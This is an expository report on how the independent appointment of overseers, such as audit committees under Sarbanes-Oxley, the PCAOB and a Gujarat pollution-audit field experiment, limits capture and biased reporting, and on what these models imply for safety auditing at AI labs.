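# Independent appointment of overseers: auditors, inspectors general, nuclear inspectors and bank risk officers as models for AI labs

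## Why it matters who appoints an overseer

An overseer is a person or firm that checks an organisation and reports what is wrong with it. Accounting firms do this for company accounts, and government inspectors do it for power plants. Often the organisation or managers being checked choose the overseer, pay for the work and can end it. An overseer who reports bad news may then lose a contract, part of a budget or a job. Independent appointment moves some of these powers to another body to reduce that risk.

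Four arrangements in the United States give overseers some independence from the people they oversee. At listed companies, an audit committee of board members who are not managers chooses the accounting firm that checks the accounts, under rules dating from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Inspectors general investigate waste, fraud and abuse inside federal agencies, and report to Congress as well as to the head of the agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, stations its own employees at nuclear plants as resident inspectors. Chief risk officers, who measure and limit the risks a bank takes, are bank employees, but at large banks they answer to a committee of the board as well as to the chief executive.

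An AI lab's safety staff test models for danger, check their safeguards and advise on whether to release them. The lab's management normally hires these staff, sets their budget and can dismiss them.

### Finding a fault and reporting it

Research on company auditors offers a simple way to think about the problem. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the probability that the auditor will both "discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report the breach". She meant the probability as the market judges it, since investors cannot watch an audit and have to estimate how good it is. Written as a product:

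quality = (chance of finding a fault) × (chance of reporting it once found)

DeAngelo's definition of audit quality is one of the two most cited, according to *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng. The other, by DeFond and Zhang, says a better audit gives greater assurance that the company's financial reports are good. DeAngelo's is more useful for comparing overseers because it separates the chance of finding a fault, which depends mostly on skill and access, from the chance of reporting it, which depends mostly on independence.

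An overseer who is better at finding faults may be less likely to report them. Suppose an organisation has 100 faults. An insider who knows its systems well finds 60 and reports 30% of those, or 18. An outsider who knows the systems less well finds 45 and reports 80% of those, or 36.

| Overseer (invented figures) | Found | Reported | Found but not reported | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 60 | 18 | 42 | 40 |
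| Outsider | 45 | 36 | 9 | 55 |

The outsider finds fewer faults than the insider but reports twice as many, 36 compared with 18. Even an insider who found all 100 faults would report only 30 if the reporting rate stayed at 30%. The outsider's advantage disappears if the share of faults the outsider finds drops from 45% to 22.5%, if the outsider's reporting rate falls from 80% to 40%, or if the insider's reporting rate rises from 30% to 60%.

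People have long defended close ties between overseers and those they oversee on the grounds that insiders know more. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes the argument that people with a stake in a matter are often those who know most about it, and reports that many accountants thought a firm with deep consulting ties to a client was better equipped to audit it. In DeAngelo's terms, this argument may well be right about the chance of finding faults, but it has no bearing on the chance of reporting them.

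The arithmetic depends on what the overseen party lets the outsider see. If managers withheld half of the relevant records and the outsider's finding rate fell in proportion, the rate would be 22.5%, which is the break-even point. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes a version of this risk for AI, in which auditors may feel pressure not to insist on enough access and rich companies can influence which auditors get privileged information. So dependence can make overseers less likely to find faults, as well as less likely to report them.

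A count of reports also misses faults that are fixed without a report, which can happen when an insider quietly raises a problem with the engineer responsible. If such conversations fixed 18 of the insider's 42 unreported faults, the insider would have dealt with as many faults as the outsider reports, although nobody outside the organisation could confirm it.

An organisation can have both kinds of overseer. If the insider and the outsider in the example worked separately, and their successes were statistically independent, together they would report about 48 of the 100 faults (1 − 0.82 × 0.64 = 0.475). If they tended to catch and report the same obvious faults, the total would be nearer to 36. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, uses the same reasoning in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, arguing that several independent audits lower the chance of failure,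 especially when their methods are uncorrelated.

### Why dependence lowers reporting

Who appoints an overseer matters most obviously because of money. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarises DeAngelo's explanation for auditing. The first audit of a new client is expensive because the accounting firm has to learn the client's business. Firms competing for the client bid below that first-year cost and expect to earn the money back in later years, when the work is easier. The client can then gain bargaining power by threatening to change auditors, because the firm would lose the later profits that were meant to cover its early loss.

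DeAngelo also saw a counterweight in the firm's other clients. A firm that covers up for one client risks losing all the rest if the truth comes out, so a firm with many clients has more to lose from dishonesty. Simunic and Stein were not fully persuaded. They wrote that nobody had shown the learning effect to be large, and that the link between a firm's size and its chance of discovering a fault remained vague. In *Does Size Matter?*, Reynolds and Francis (2000) measured dependence at the local office that issued the audit report, comparing each client with that office's clientele, because a client that matters little to a national firm may matter a great deal to one office.

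An employee is an extreme case of this dependence. A safety researcher on a lab's staff has one employer and no other clients to lose by giving in to it, although their professional reputation and the prospect of work elsewhere may give them some of the same reason to resist pressure.

Overseers can also come to favour the party they oversee without being threatened and without noticing. Bazerman and Lowenstein, in *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that people with a stake in a conclusion give too much weight to the evidence for it and discount the rest. Because this bias is mostly unconscious, they expected training and tougher sanctions to do little, and wanted to remove the conflict of interest itself. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues used the term "moral seduction" for the slow build-up of such pressure on professionals who believe they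 are doing nothing wrong, but accepted that removing every conflict of interest would cost too much.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors' judgments depend on who hires them. The study used 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each read five accounting problems to which the rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor considering putting money into it. The auditors "hired" by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor (p = .037). The company's auditors also made valuations that were more favorable to it, but that difference was not statistically significant.

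Both groups came from the same firm and read the same problems, so the result isolates the effect of the employer. That effect is much smaller than in the invented example. The two groups objected 71% and 79% of the time. If real reporting rates differed by only that much, an outsider would have to find more than about 90% as many faults as the insider to report more of them. There is reason to expect a larger gap in practice, because the auditors stood to lose no fee or job and had cause to be on their guard. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, and had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

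In a second experiment, 112 members of the public played the buyers and sellers of a company and the agents who advised them. The agents also valued the company privately, and were offered a bonus if their valuation came close to one by a neutral panel of professors. The side they had worked for still biased their private valuations. This fits Bazerman and Lowenstein's doubts about incentives, though the basic bonus was only $3.

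Apollo Research expects similar behaviour inside AI labs, where internal auditors may show "anticipatory obedience" or go easy on colleagues they do not want to slow down. This prediction is based on general experience of organisations, not on measurements from labs.

### Capture

Capture happens when an overseer gradually comes to share the interests of the party it oversees. Economists and lawyers developed the idea for government regulators, whom the regulated industry usually neither hires nor pays directly. Capture could therefore undermine any plan that relies on having someone other than the overseen party appoint the overseer.

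*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) distinguishes two ways an industry can capture its regulator. In the traditional theory, officials act out of self-interest, because their agency depends on the industry for funds or because they hope for better-paid jobs there. Kwak adds that officials can also come to see the world as the industry does. According to ProMarket's account of his argument, regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people they see as having higher status, and people they know socially.

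Regulatory capture is hard to prove. Kwak opens with a customer's lawsuit against Citibank over credit card late fees. During the case, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that favoured Citibank. Twenty-five states backed the customer, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and ruled for the bank. Because a single national rule arguably made credit cheaper, the decision alone does not show that the regulator had abandoned the public interest. Kwak also distinguishes strong capture, where regulation harms the public, from weak capture, where it still does some good but less than it should.

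In *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) surveyed staff at two Dutch financial supervisory agencies. Staff who had worked in the financial sector were more likely to identify with it, and those who identified with it performed their supervisory tasks less well. This link was weaker among staff who identified strongly as professional supervisors. The survey cannot establish cause and effect, but it points to a recruitment problem, because about half of Dutch supervisors came from the industry and the agencies needed their expertise.

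The same problem is worse in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions, all present in AI, that make capture more likely: fast technical change, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and resources concentrated in a few companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that many of the people qualified to audit the most advanced AI companies also own shares in them. It suggests that nobody who directly owns shares in a company should lead an audit of it, and that everyone else on the audit should disclose any shares they hold.

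### The six parts of an appointment

"Independent appointment" covers several separate powers, and an organisation can give up one while keeping the others. For example, a board might choose a safety auditor while management still controls the auditor's budget. The six parts below let readers compare arrangements that otherwise look very different.

1. *Who selects the overseer.* The appointing body is whoever has this power. A company that picks its own auditor can shop around for a lenient one. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, who compared auditing in nine high-risk settings, point out that every auditor wants to be chosen again. One whom the audited company selects has a reason to be lenient, and one whom a public body selects has a reason to do good work.

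2. *Who sets pay and budget.* Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. A fee that stays the same whatever the verdict is not a full answer, according to Brundage and colleagues, because the auditor may still expect future work to depend on a favourable result. The budget matters separately from the fee or salary, since an overseer with secure pay but no staff or computing power will find little.

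3. *Who can remove the overseer, and on what grounds.* A removal protection is a rule that limits who may dismiss an overseer, for what reasons or with what notice. The power to dismiss can have an effect even if nobody uses it, because an overseer who could lose the job over one unwelcome report has a reason to soften it. A duty to give reasons in advance makes such a dismissal harder to hide. The same duty also makes it harder to get rid of an overseer who is simply bad at the work.

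4. *How long the post lasts.* Hugill and colleagues found that audit teams recorded fewer violations at suppliers they had visited before. Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, linked longer service by a company's auditor to slower discovery of errors in its accounts. A Harvard Business School summary of earlier research by Short and Toffel also lists a long relationship among the conditions that go with leniency. These results favour a rotation limit, a maximum time that an overseer may spend on one organisation or site. But Hugill and colleagues also found that less experienced or less trained teams recorded fewer violations, so a limit that is too short could throw away the knowledge that makes an overseer useful.

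5. *Who receives the reports.* If a report goes only to the managers responsible for the fault, they can bury it. Under dual reporting the overseer reports both to the head of the organisation and to a second body, such as a board committee or a legislature. The second body can act on the report, and regular contact with it may offset some of the social pull of the overseen party. Bazerman and Lowenstein observed that auditors often socialise with the people they audit and rarely have ties to the investors whom a false report would hurt.

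6. *What access and qualifications the overseer has.* These largely fix the chance of finding a fault. Internal auditors already know the product and can reach the relevant records, while outsiders need a contract, a legal mandate or a security clearance. Stein and colleagues expect public bodies to have the strongest claim to access among outside auditors, but also to be slow to shift resources, and to build up technical skill mainly where the public cares about the risk.

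## Company auditors chosen by board audit committees

A company on a US stock exchange pays the outside accounting firm that checks its yearly accounts. Before 2002, the company's managers usually picked the firm and negotiated its fee, even though the accounts largely record how those managers have performed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved these powers to the board's audit committee, made up of independent directors who hold no management job at the company and have no disqualifying financial tie to it.

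### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company in Houston, collapsed in late 2001 after investors learned how much debt it had kept off its books. It had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000. According to a U.S. Senate subcommittee that investigated Enron's board in 2002, about $25 million of that was for auditing and about $27 million was for consulting.

Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron and helped design some of its most complex deals. It charged $5.7 million for advice on two groups of these deals, on top of its normal audit fees, and then checked the accounts that contained them. Enron called this arrangement "an integrated audit". Most directors were comfortable with it, and the chairman of the audit committee, Robert Jaedicke, thought Enron gained a lot from having Andersen involved day to day.

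Enron had an audit committee that reviewed Andersen's independence every year, but the committee did little beyond asking Andersen. Jaedicke, who had led the committee for more than ten years, rarely spoke to Andersen outside formal meetings, and none of the other members whom the subcommittee interviewed had ever done so. In March 2001 Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from overseeing the Enron work at Enron's request. The directors said they had not known. Enron's managers could therefore get rid of an unwelcome overseer without dismissing the firm or telling the committee.

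A senator asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to management. He said he had not, and that auditors "would not last very long if they did that".

Enron's fees made up less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. By DeAngelo's argument, Andersen should have been hard to sway because it had so many other clients to lose. It lost those clients and collapsed in 2002. But Enron was one of Andersen's largest clients and mattered most to its Houston office, and Reynolds and Francis measured dependence by office.

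### Section 301 and Rule 10A-3

Section 301 of the act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets, to make stock exchanges refuse to list any company whose audit committee fell short of certain standards. The SEC did this in 2003 with Rule 10A-3. A company that breaks the rule gets a chance to fix the problem before it loses its listing.

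Under the current rules in eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, every member of the committee must sit on the board and pass two tests of independence. The first bars members from accepting any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company, however small, except pay for serving on the board and its committees. The ban extends to fees paid to a member's spouse, or to a law firm, bank or consultancy where the member is a partner.

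Under the second test, a member may not be an "affiliated person", meaning someone who controls the company, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it. Anyone who owns no more than 10% of the voting shares and is not an executive officer passes automatically. A larger shareholder may also pass, depending on the facts.

Rule 10A-3 would disqualify Lord Wakeham, a member of Enron's audit committee, because Enron paid him $72,000 for consulting in 2000. John Mendelsohn, another member, was president of a cancer centre that had received nearly $600,000 from Enron and its chairman over five years. Those gifts would not disqualify him under the rule, because they were not fees for advice. The SEC left ties of this kind to the exchanges, which have stricter rules.

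The audit committee is "directly responsible" for appointing, paying, retaining and overseeing the auditor. The SEC explained in *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003) that an auditor who sees management as its employer may lack the right incentive to raise concerns, so the committee should do the hiring, the evaluation and any firing. The committee also has the final say on all audit fees and terms. Shareholders may still vote on the choice of auditor, but the committee must make the recommendation.

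The auditor reports directly to the audit committee, which is responsible for resolving disagreements between the auditor and managers about financial reporting. The committee must also set up a confidential, anonymous way for employees to raise concerns about accounting.

The company must pay whatever the committee decides is appropriate for the auditor, for the committee's lawyers and other advisers, and for its running costs. The SEC reasoned that the committee and its advisers would be less willing to confront managers who controlled their money. It considered capping this spending, but most commenters opposed a cap, and the final rule has none.

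The auditor has little protection from removal by the committee itself, which can dismiss it without showing cause. A separate SEC rule makes it difficult to do this quietly. The company must announce a change of auditor within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the departing firm over accounting, and that firm must state in a public letter whether it agrees with the company's account.

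Rule 10A-3 also leaves out internal auditors, the employees who check a company's controls. In 2003 the SEC asked whether the audit committee should appoint and pay them too. Most commenters opposed this, and the SEC did not add the requirement. An AI lab's safety staff are in much the same position as internal auditors, so even an exact copy of the rule would not protect them.

### Rules that support the committee

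Other parts of the act limit what an auditor can sell to a client, how long a partner can work on its audit, and how soon an auditor can take a job there.

| Rule | What it requires | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Banned services (section 201) | An auditor may not keep a client's books, design its financial systems, value its assets, do its internal auditing or act as its manager, banker or lawyer | Tax advice and some other services, if the audit committee approves them in advance |
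| Partner rotation (section 203) | The lead partner and the reviewing partner must leave the client's audit after five years in a row | The accounting firm can stay indefinitely |
| Waiting period (section 206) | A firm may not audit a company if the chief executive or a top finance officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year | The person can take the job at once if the company changes auditor |

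The ban on non-audit services would have ended Enron's integrated audit. Partner rotation replaces the lead partner but not the firm, so the new partner still takes over a valuable account that colleagues want to keep.

### The board that inspects auditors

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditing firms, which had previously reviewed one another. The PCAOB registers firms, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes violations. It inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. In 2024 it inspected 232 firms and 930 audits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator*.

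The SEC, not accounting firms, appoints the PCAOB's five members and approves its budget. A yearly fee on public companies and securities brokers pays for most of that budget. Congress originally allowed the SEC to remove a member only for good cause. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that protection unconstitutional, so the SEC can now remove members at will.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. That December the PCAOB voted to cut its members' pay by roughly half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). Its 2026 budget is $362.1 million, down 9.4% from 2025, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. The budget had grown by roughly 40% between 2022 and 2025, according to Bloomberg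 Government's *US Audit Board Needs Structural Reform, Insulation From Politics* (2026). The PCAOB has since approved a 2027 budget of $350 million, which still needs the SEC's approval, according to Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026).

The SEC also replaced all but one member of the PCAOB's board. The new leadership has proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest accounting firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, as Law360 reported in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August 2026 the PCAOB was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026).

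That same month the PCAOB published unusually good results for the four largest accounting firms. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits they examined at these firms in 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023. At Ernst & Young the rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% over three years.

George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, examined these figures in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He put the odds of the overall drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, and calculated that the rate would have been 14% to 17% if the earlier trend had continued. The four reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, while the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer suspects that the PCAOB's members or the SEC removed findings that the inspectors had proposed, though he calls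 this speculation, and outsiders cannot check because the review process is confidential.

One possible, less worrying explanation is that the firms improved. Another is that the inspectors picked different kinds of audit. The PCAOB does not choose audits at random, so a change in selection could move the rate without any change in quality. Kramer also points out that the PCAOB's chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work for Ernst & Young, and he asks whether they recused themselves from decisions about that firm.

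The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's quality controls and to keep reviewing individual audits as a check. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, he argued that a handful of audits reveals little about the system that produced them. He gave the example of Andersen, where some people knew the right accounting answer but the firm had no reliable way of making it prevail. Christina Ho, a former PCAOB member, has also criticised the focus on individual audits, so the idea has support beyond the new leadership.

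Whatever caused the 2025 results, the PCAOB's independence from accounting firms did not protect it from the SEC. The SEC could choose PCAOB members, remove them and control the budget, and it used all three powers within about a year.

### Whether committees really choose

The law gives the choice of auditor to the audit committee, but several studies suggest that managers have kept much of their influence.

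*Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright, 2010) reports on interviews with 30 managers and partners at large accounting firms. The interviewees described audit committees as more active, expert and powerful than before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But many also said that company management still had the most influence over hiring and dismissing auditors, and that committees often expected auditors and management to settle disputes between themselves.

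In *How Do Regulatory Reforms to Enhance Auditor Independence Work in Practice?*, Fiolleau, Hoang and colleagues (2013) followed one large company while accounting firms competed for its audit. Managers dominated the process, and the competing firms worked hard to show managers how responsive they would be. The case shows how a committee can hold the formal power while managers shape the options it sees, although one company cannot show how common this is.

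Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux and colleagues (2015) looked for the same influence across many companies in *Management Influence on Auditor Selection and Subsequent Impairments of Auditor Independence during the Post-SOX Period*. They found that companies favoured accounting firms where their executives had once worked, and that there were signs of weaker auditor independence after such appointments. The preference alone could be harmless, since a former employee may know that a firm is good, but the signs of weaker independence are harder to explain by such knowledge.

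Audit committees have practical reasons to defer to managers. Their members work part-time, while managers deal with the auditor throughout the year. The SEC accepted in 2003 that a committee depends to some degree on what managers tell it.

The evidence on dismissal is more encouraging. Managers dislike warnings that their company might not survive, and may want to punish the auditor who issues one. *Audit Committee Characteristics and Auditor Dismissals Following "New" Going-Concern Reports* (Carcello and Neal, 2003) found that companies with more independent audit committees were less likely to dismiss the auditor after such a warning. The data came from before the act, when companies had more freedom over who sat on the committee, so better-run companies may have both chosen more independent committees and been less inclined to dismiss their auditors. Still, even a committee that only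 approves the managers' choice of auditor may later protect that auditor from dismissal.

### Whether audits improved

Some of the clearest evidence of improvement concerns inspection. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. These auditors were of lower quality than those that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to receive a warning from the next auditor that the company might not survive.

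Some foreign governments kept the PCAOB's inspectors out. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used this to compare auditors of US-listed foreign companies whom the PCAOB could inspect with those whom it could not. Auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a company might not survive and reported more weaknesses in companies' controls. This is a better test than comparing audits before and after 2002, because both groups experienced the same scandals and the same economy.

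Nobody has isolated the effect of audit committees in the same way. New powers for committees, the ban on consulting, inspections and criminal penalties for executives all arrived within a few years of each other, and Andersen's collapse had frightened the whole profession. In *SOX after Ten Years*, Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 papers and concluded that financial reporting appeared to have improved, but that the research linking the improvement to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was weak.

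Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, made the strongest case against the reform in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). She argued that Congress legislated in a panic and ignored existing research. She counted 25 studies of whether consulting work harms audits and concluded that 19 did not support a ban. She also found little evidence that a fully independent audit committee does better than one where only most members are independent. She proposed making such rules optional for companies.

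Prentice and Spence (2007) replied in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance: How Wise Is the Received Wisdom?* that Romano had understated the research in favour of the act, and that newer studies gave it stronger support. Others have pointed out that the ideas were not improvised, since the SEC had encouraged independent audit committees from the 1940s. That history does not really answer Romano, who agreed that the proposals were old but objected that their supporters had never shown they worked.

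A better answer is that the older studies could easily have missed a real effect. Researchers cannot see audit quality directly, so they rely on rough signs of it, such as unusual accounting entries or later corrections, and serious fraud is rare. The 19 unsupportive studies are therefore weaker evidence against the ban than their number suggests. Romano's point about the burden of proof still holds, because Congress imposed a costly rule on thousands of companies without good evidence that it would help, and there is still little evidence for the committee's part in it.

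There is also reason to expect a modest effect. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found only a small gap even between auditors working for the company and those working for an outside investor. Sarbanes-Oxley made a smaller change, since the auditor still works for the company but answers to a different group within it.

### What would carry over to AI labs

Anthropic, the AI lab that makes the Claude models, became a public company in November 2026 and now has to follow Rule 10A-3. The rule requires newly public companies to have one independent audit committee member at first, a majority within 90 days and a fully independent committee within a year. For Anthropic, the last two deadlines fall in about mid-February and November 2027.

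Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares, describes an unusual structure. A single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company", a status that exempts companies from some governance rules but not from Rule 10A-3.

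Dario and Daniela Amodei are executives as well as founders, so they cannot sit on the audit committee. Directors whom the founders help to elect may serve on it if they meet the two tests. The SEC's draft rule would have disqualified the "designee" of a controlling shareholder, but the SEC dropped the word in 2003 after people objected that it might rule out every director at a company with one dominant owner.

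An audit committee's independence depends on how its members are chosen. Carcello, Neal and colleagues (2011), in *CEO Involvement in Selecting Board Members, Audit Committee Effectiveness, and Restatements*, found that companies with independent and expert audit committees had to correct their accounts less often, but only where the chief executive had no part in choosing directors. An AI lab whose founders choose the board could therefore meet every requirement of Rule 10A-3 and still get little benefit.

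None of the committee's duties under the rule covers the safety of AI models. The auditor checks financial statements. The complaints channel is for accounting and auditing, so an employee who believed the lab had ignored a failed safety test would have no right to use it unless the problem also affected the accounts.

Delaware corporate law, which governs Anthropic, comes closer. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety, which was central to the business. A Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed. Boeing's audit committee dealt with risk, but the court found the committee had not specifically addressed aircraft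 safety.

By analogy, the directors of an AI lab probably need some system for monitoring dangerous models. The standard is low because shareholders must show that directors acted in bad faith, for example by making no real attempt to set up such a system. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Neither duty requires the board to hire an outside safety auditor or stops managers from choosing one.

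A lab could adopt most of the mechanism voluntarily. Its board could form a committee of independent directors to choose the external safety auditor, set the fee, receive the reports and settle disputes with management. The committee could hire its own technical advisers from a budget that managers do not control. The lab could announce any change of auditor and publish the departing firm's account of it. The ban on consulting is also easy to adapt. A firm that designs a lab's safeguards should not certify them. As the Carl Bass case shows, the committee should also hear about any request to take an individual off the audit.

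Other features of the audit committee model depend on conditions that AI labs do not share. The company would still pay the auditor, who would still want to keep the client even if a committee controlled the fee. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, tested a more thorough change, in which the inspected factories neither chose nor directly paid their auditors. Auditors could also depend more on each client in AI than in accounting. The four largest accounting firms have thousands of clients between them, whereas a firm that audits only the most advanced AI developers has a handful of possible clients and could be ruined by losing one.

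Directors' loyalty to shareholders is a deeper problem. False accounts hurt shareholders, who elect the directors, so an audit committee that demands honest accounts serves the people who put it there. The SEC said one purpose of the reform was to align auditors with shareholders. But a dangerous AI model could mostly harm people who own no shares, and shareholders might even gain from a lenient safety audit that allows an earlier release. Independence from management would not fix this, and Rule 10A-3 lets committee members own shares. Trustees with no financial interest, like Anthropic's, are better placed to choose directors to oversee safety audits, provided others cannot easily overrule them.

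Financial auditors also work within a system that took decades to build. Accounting standards define what counts as an error. States license accountants, and a firm cannot audit a listed company without registering with the PCAOB. Investors who buy shares relying on false accounts can sue the auditor who approved them. AI safety auditing is only beginning to develop similar standards, licensing and liability, although state laws and a voluntary White House accord are increasing demand for it. Without an agreed standard, a lab can present an auditor's adverse finding as a difference of opinion, and a committee of non-specialists would have little basis for deciding who is right.

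## An experiment on who picks and pays the auditor

A field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, took the choice and payment of auditors away from the plants being audited. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it for two years with the state's environmental regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). It covered 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat.

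### The ordinary system

Under a 1996 court order, highly polluting plants in Gujarat must submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. When the experiment began, each plant chose its own auditor and negotiated the fee.

The scheme had some safeguards on paper. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

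Judging by the prices, many auditors were probably not taking the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees. The regulator trusted the reports so little that its review of them was mostly a formality.

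### What the researchers changed

The researchers randomly placed 233 plants in a new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

| | Ordinary system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Fee | Negotiated with the plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed at 45,000 rupees, from a central pool |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew to expect | A second team repeated 20% of readings |
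| Pay for accuracy | None | Added in the second year |

The researchers raised the money for the central pool, so plants in the changed system did not pay for their audits. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed the same.

To learn the true readings, the researchers sent staff from engineering colleges to the plants unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places in the same way as the auditors. They were certified to audit a different class of plant, so they never competed for this work. Near the end of the second year, they took repeat measurements at a sample of plants in the ordinary system, and the researchers kept those results from the regulator.

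Repeat measurements are an imperfect check on an auditor's readings because emissions vary from day to day. Plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their pollution controls harder that day, so an honest auditor might have recorded less pollution than the colleges did. But plants had the same notice in both systems, so the notice cannot easily explain a difference between the two systems.

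### What happened to reports and pollution

In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

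The changed system cut these false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some misreporting continued. Auditors still put 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, while 14% of the repeat measurements fell there.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. So even if the more honest firms were keener to join the new system, that does not explain the result. In the smaller sample with repeat measurements, the difference within firms was in the same direction but was not statistically significant (p = .12).

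The changed system probably improved both parts of audit quality as DeAngelo defines it. The higher fee covered the cost of sampling, so auditors could find violations they had not looked for before. They also had less to lose by reporting what they found.

Plants in the changed system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the ordinary system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network to which the four researchers belong, gives the fall as 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system widened the gap. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

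The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts. They were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Better audits therefore reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

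### Which change mattered

The trial shows that the package worked, but not how much of the effect came from taking the choice of auditor away from plants. Every plant in the changed system got a randomly assigned auditor, the pooled fee and the chance of repeat measurements, and there were too few plants to test each part separately.

They also argued that the parts depend on one another. If nobody repeats the measurements, a plant can bribe an auditor it did not choose. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when their work is checked. If the fee does not cover the cost of sampling, a randomly assigned auditor may still invent the numbers.

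The pay for accuracy started a year after the other changes. Auditors in the changed system reported higher pollution from the first season, so the other changes had an effect without it. Their readings then drifted down, probably because plants were cleaning up, and jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy pay began. Readings in the ordinary system did not jump at that point.

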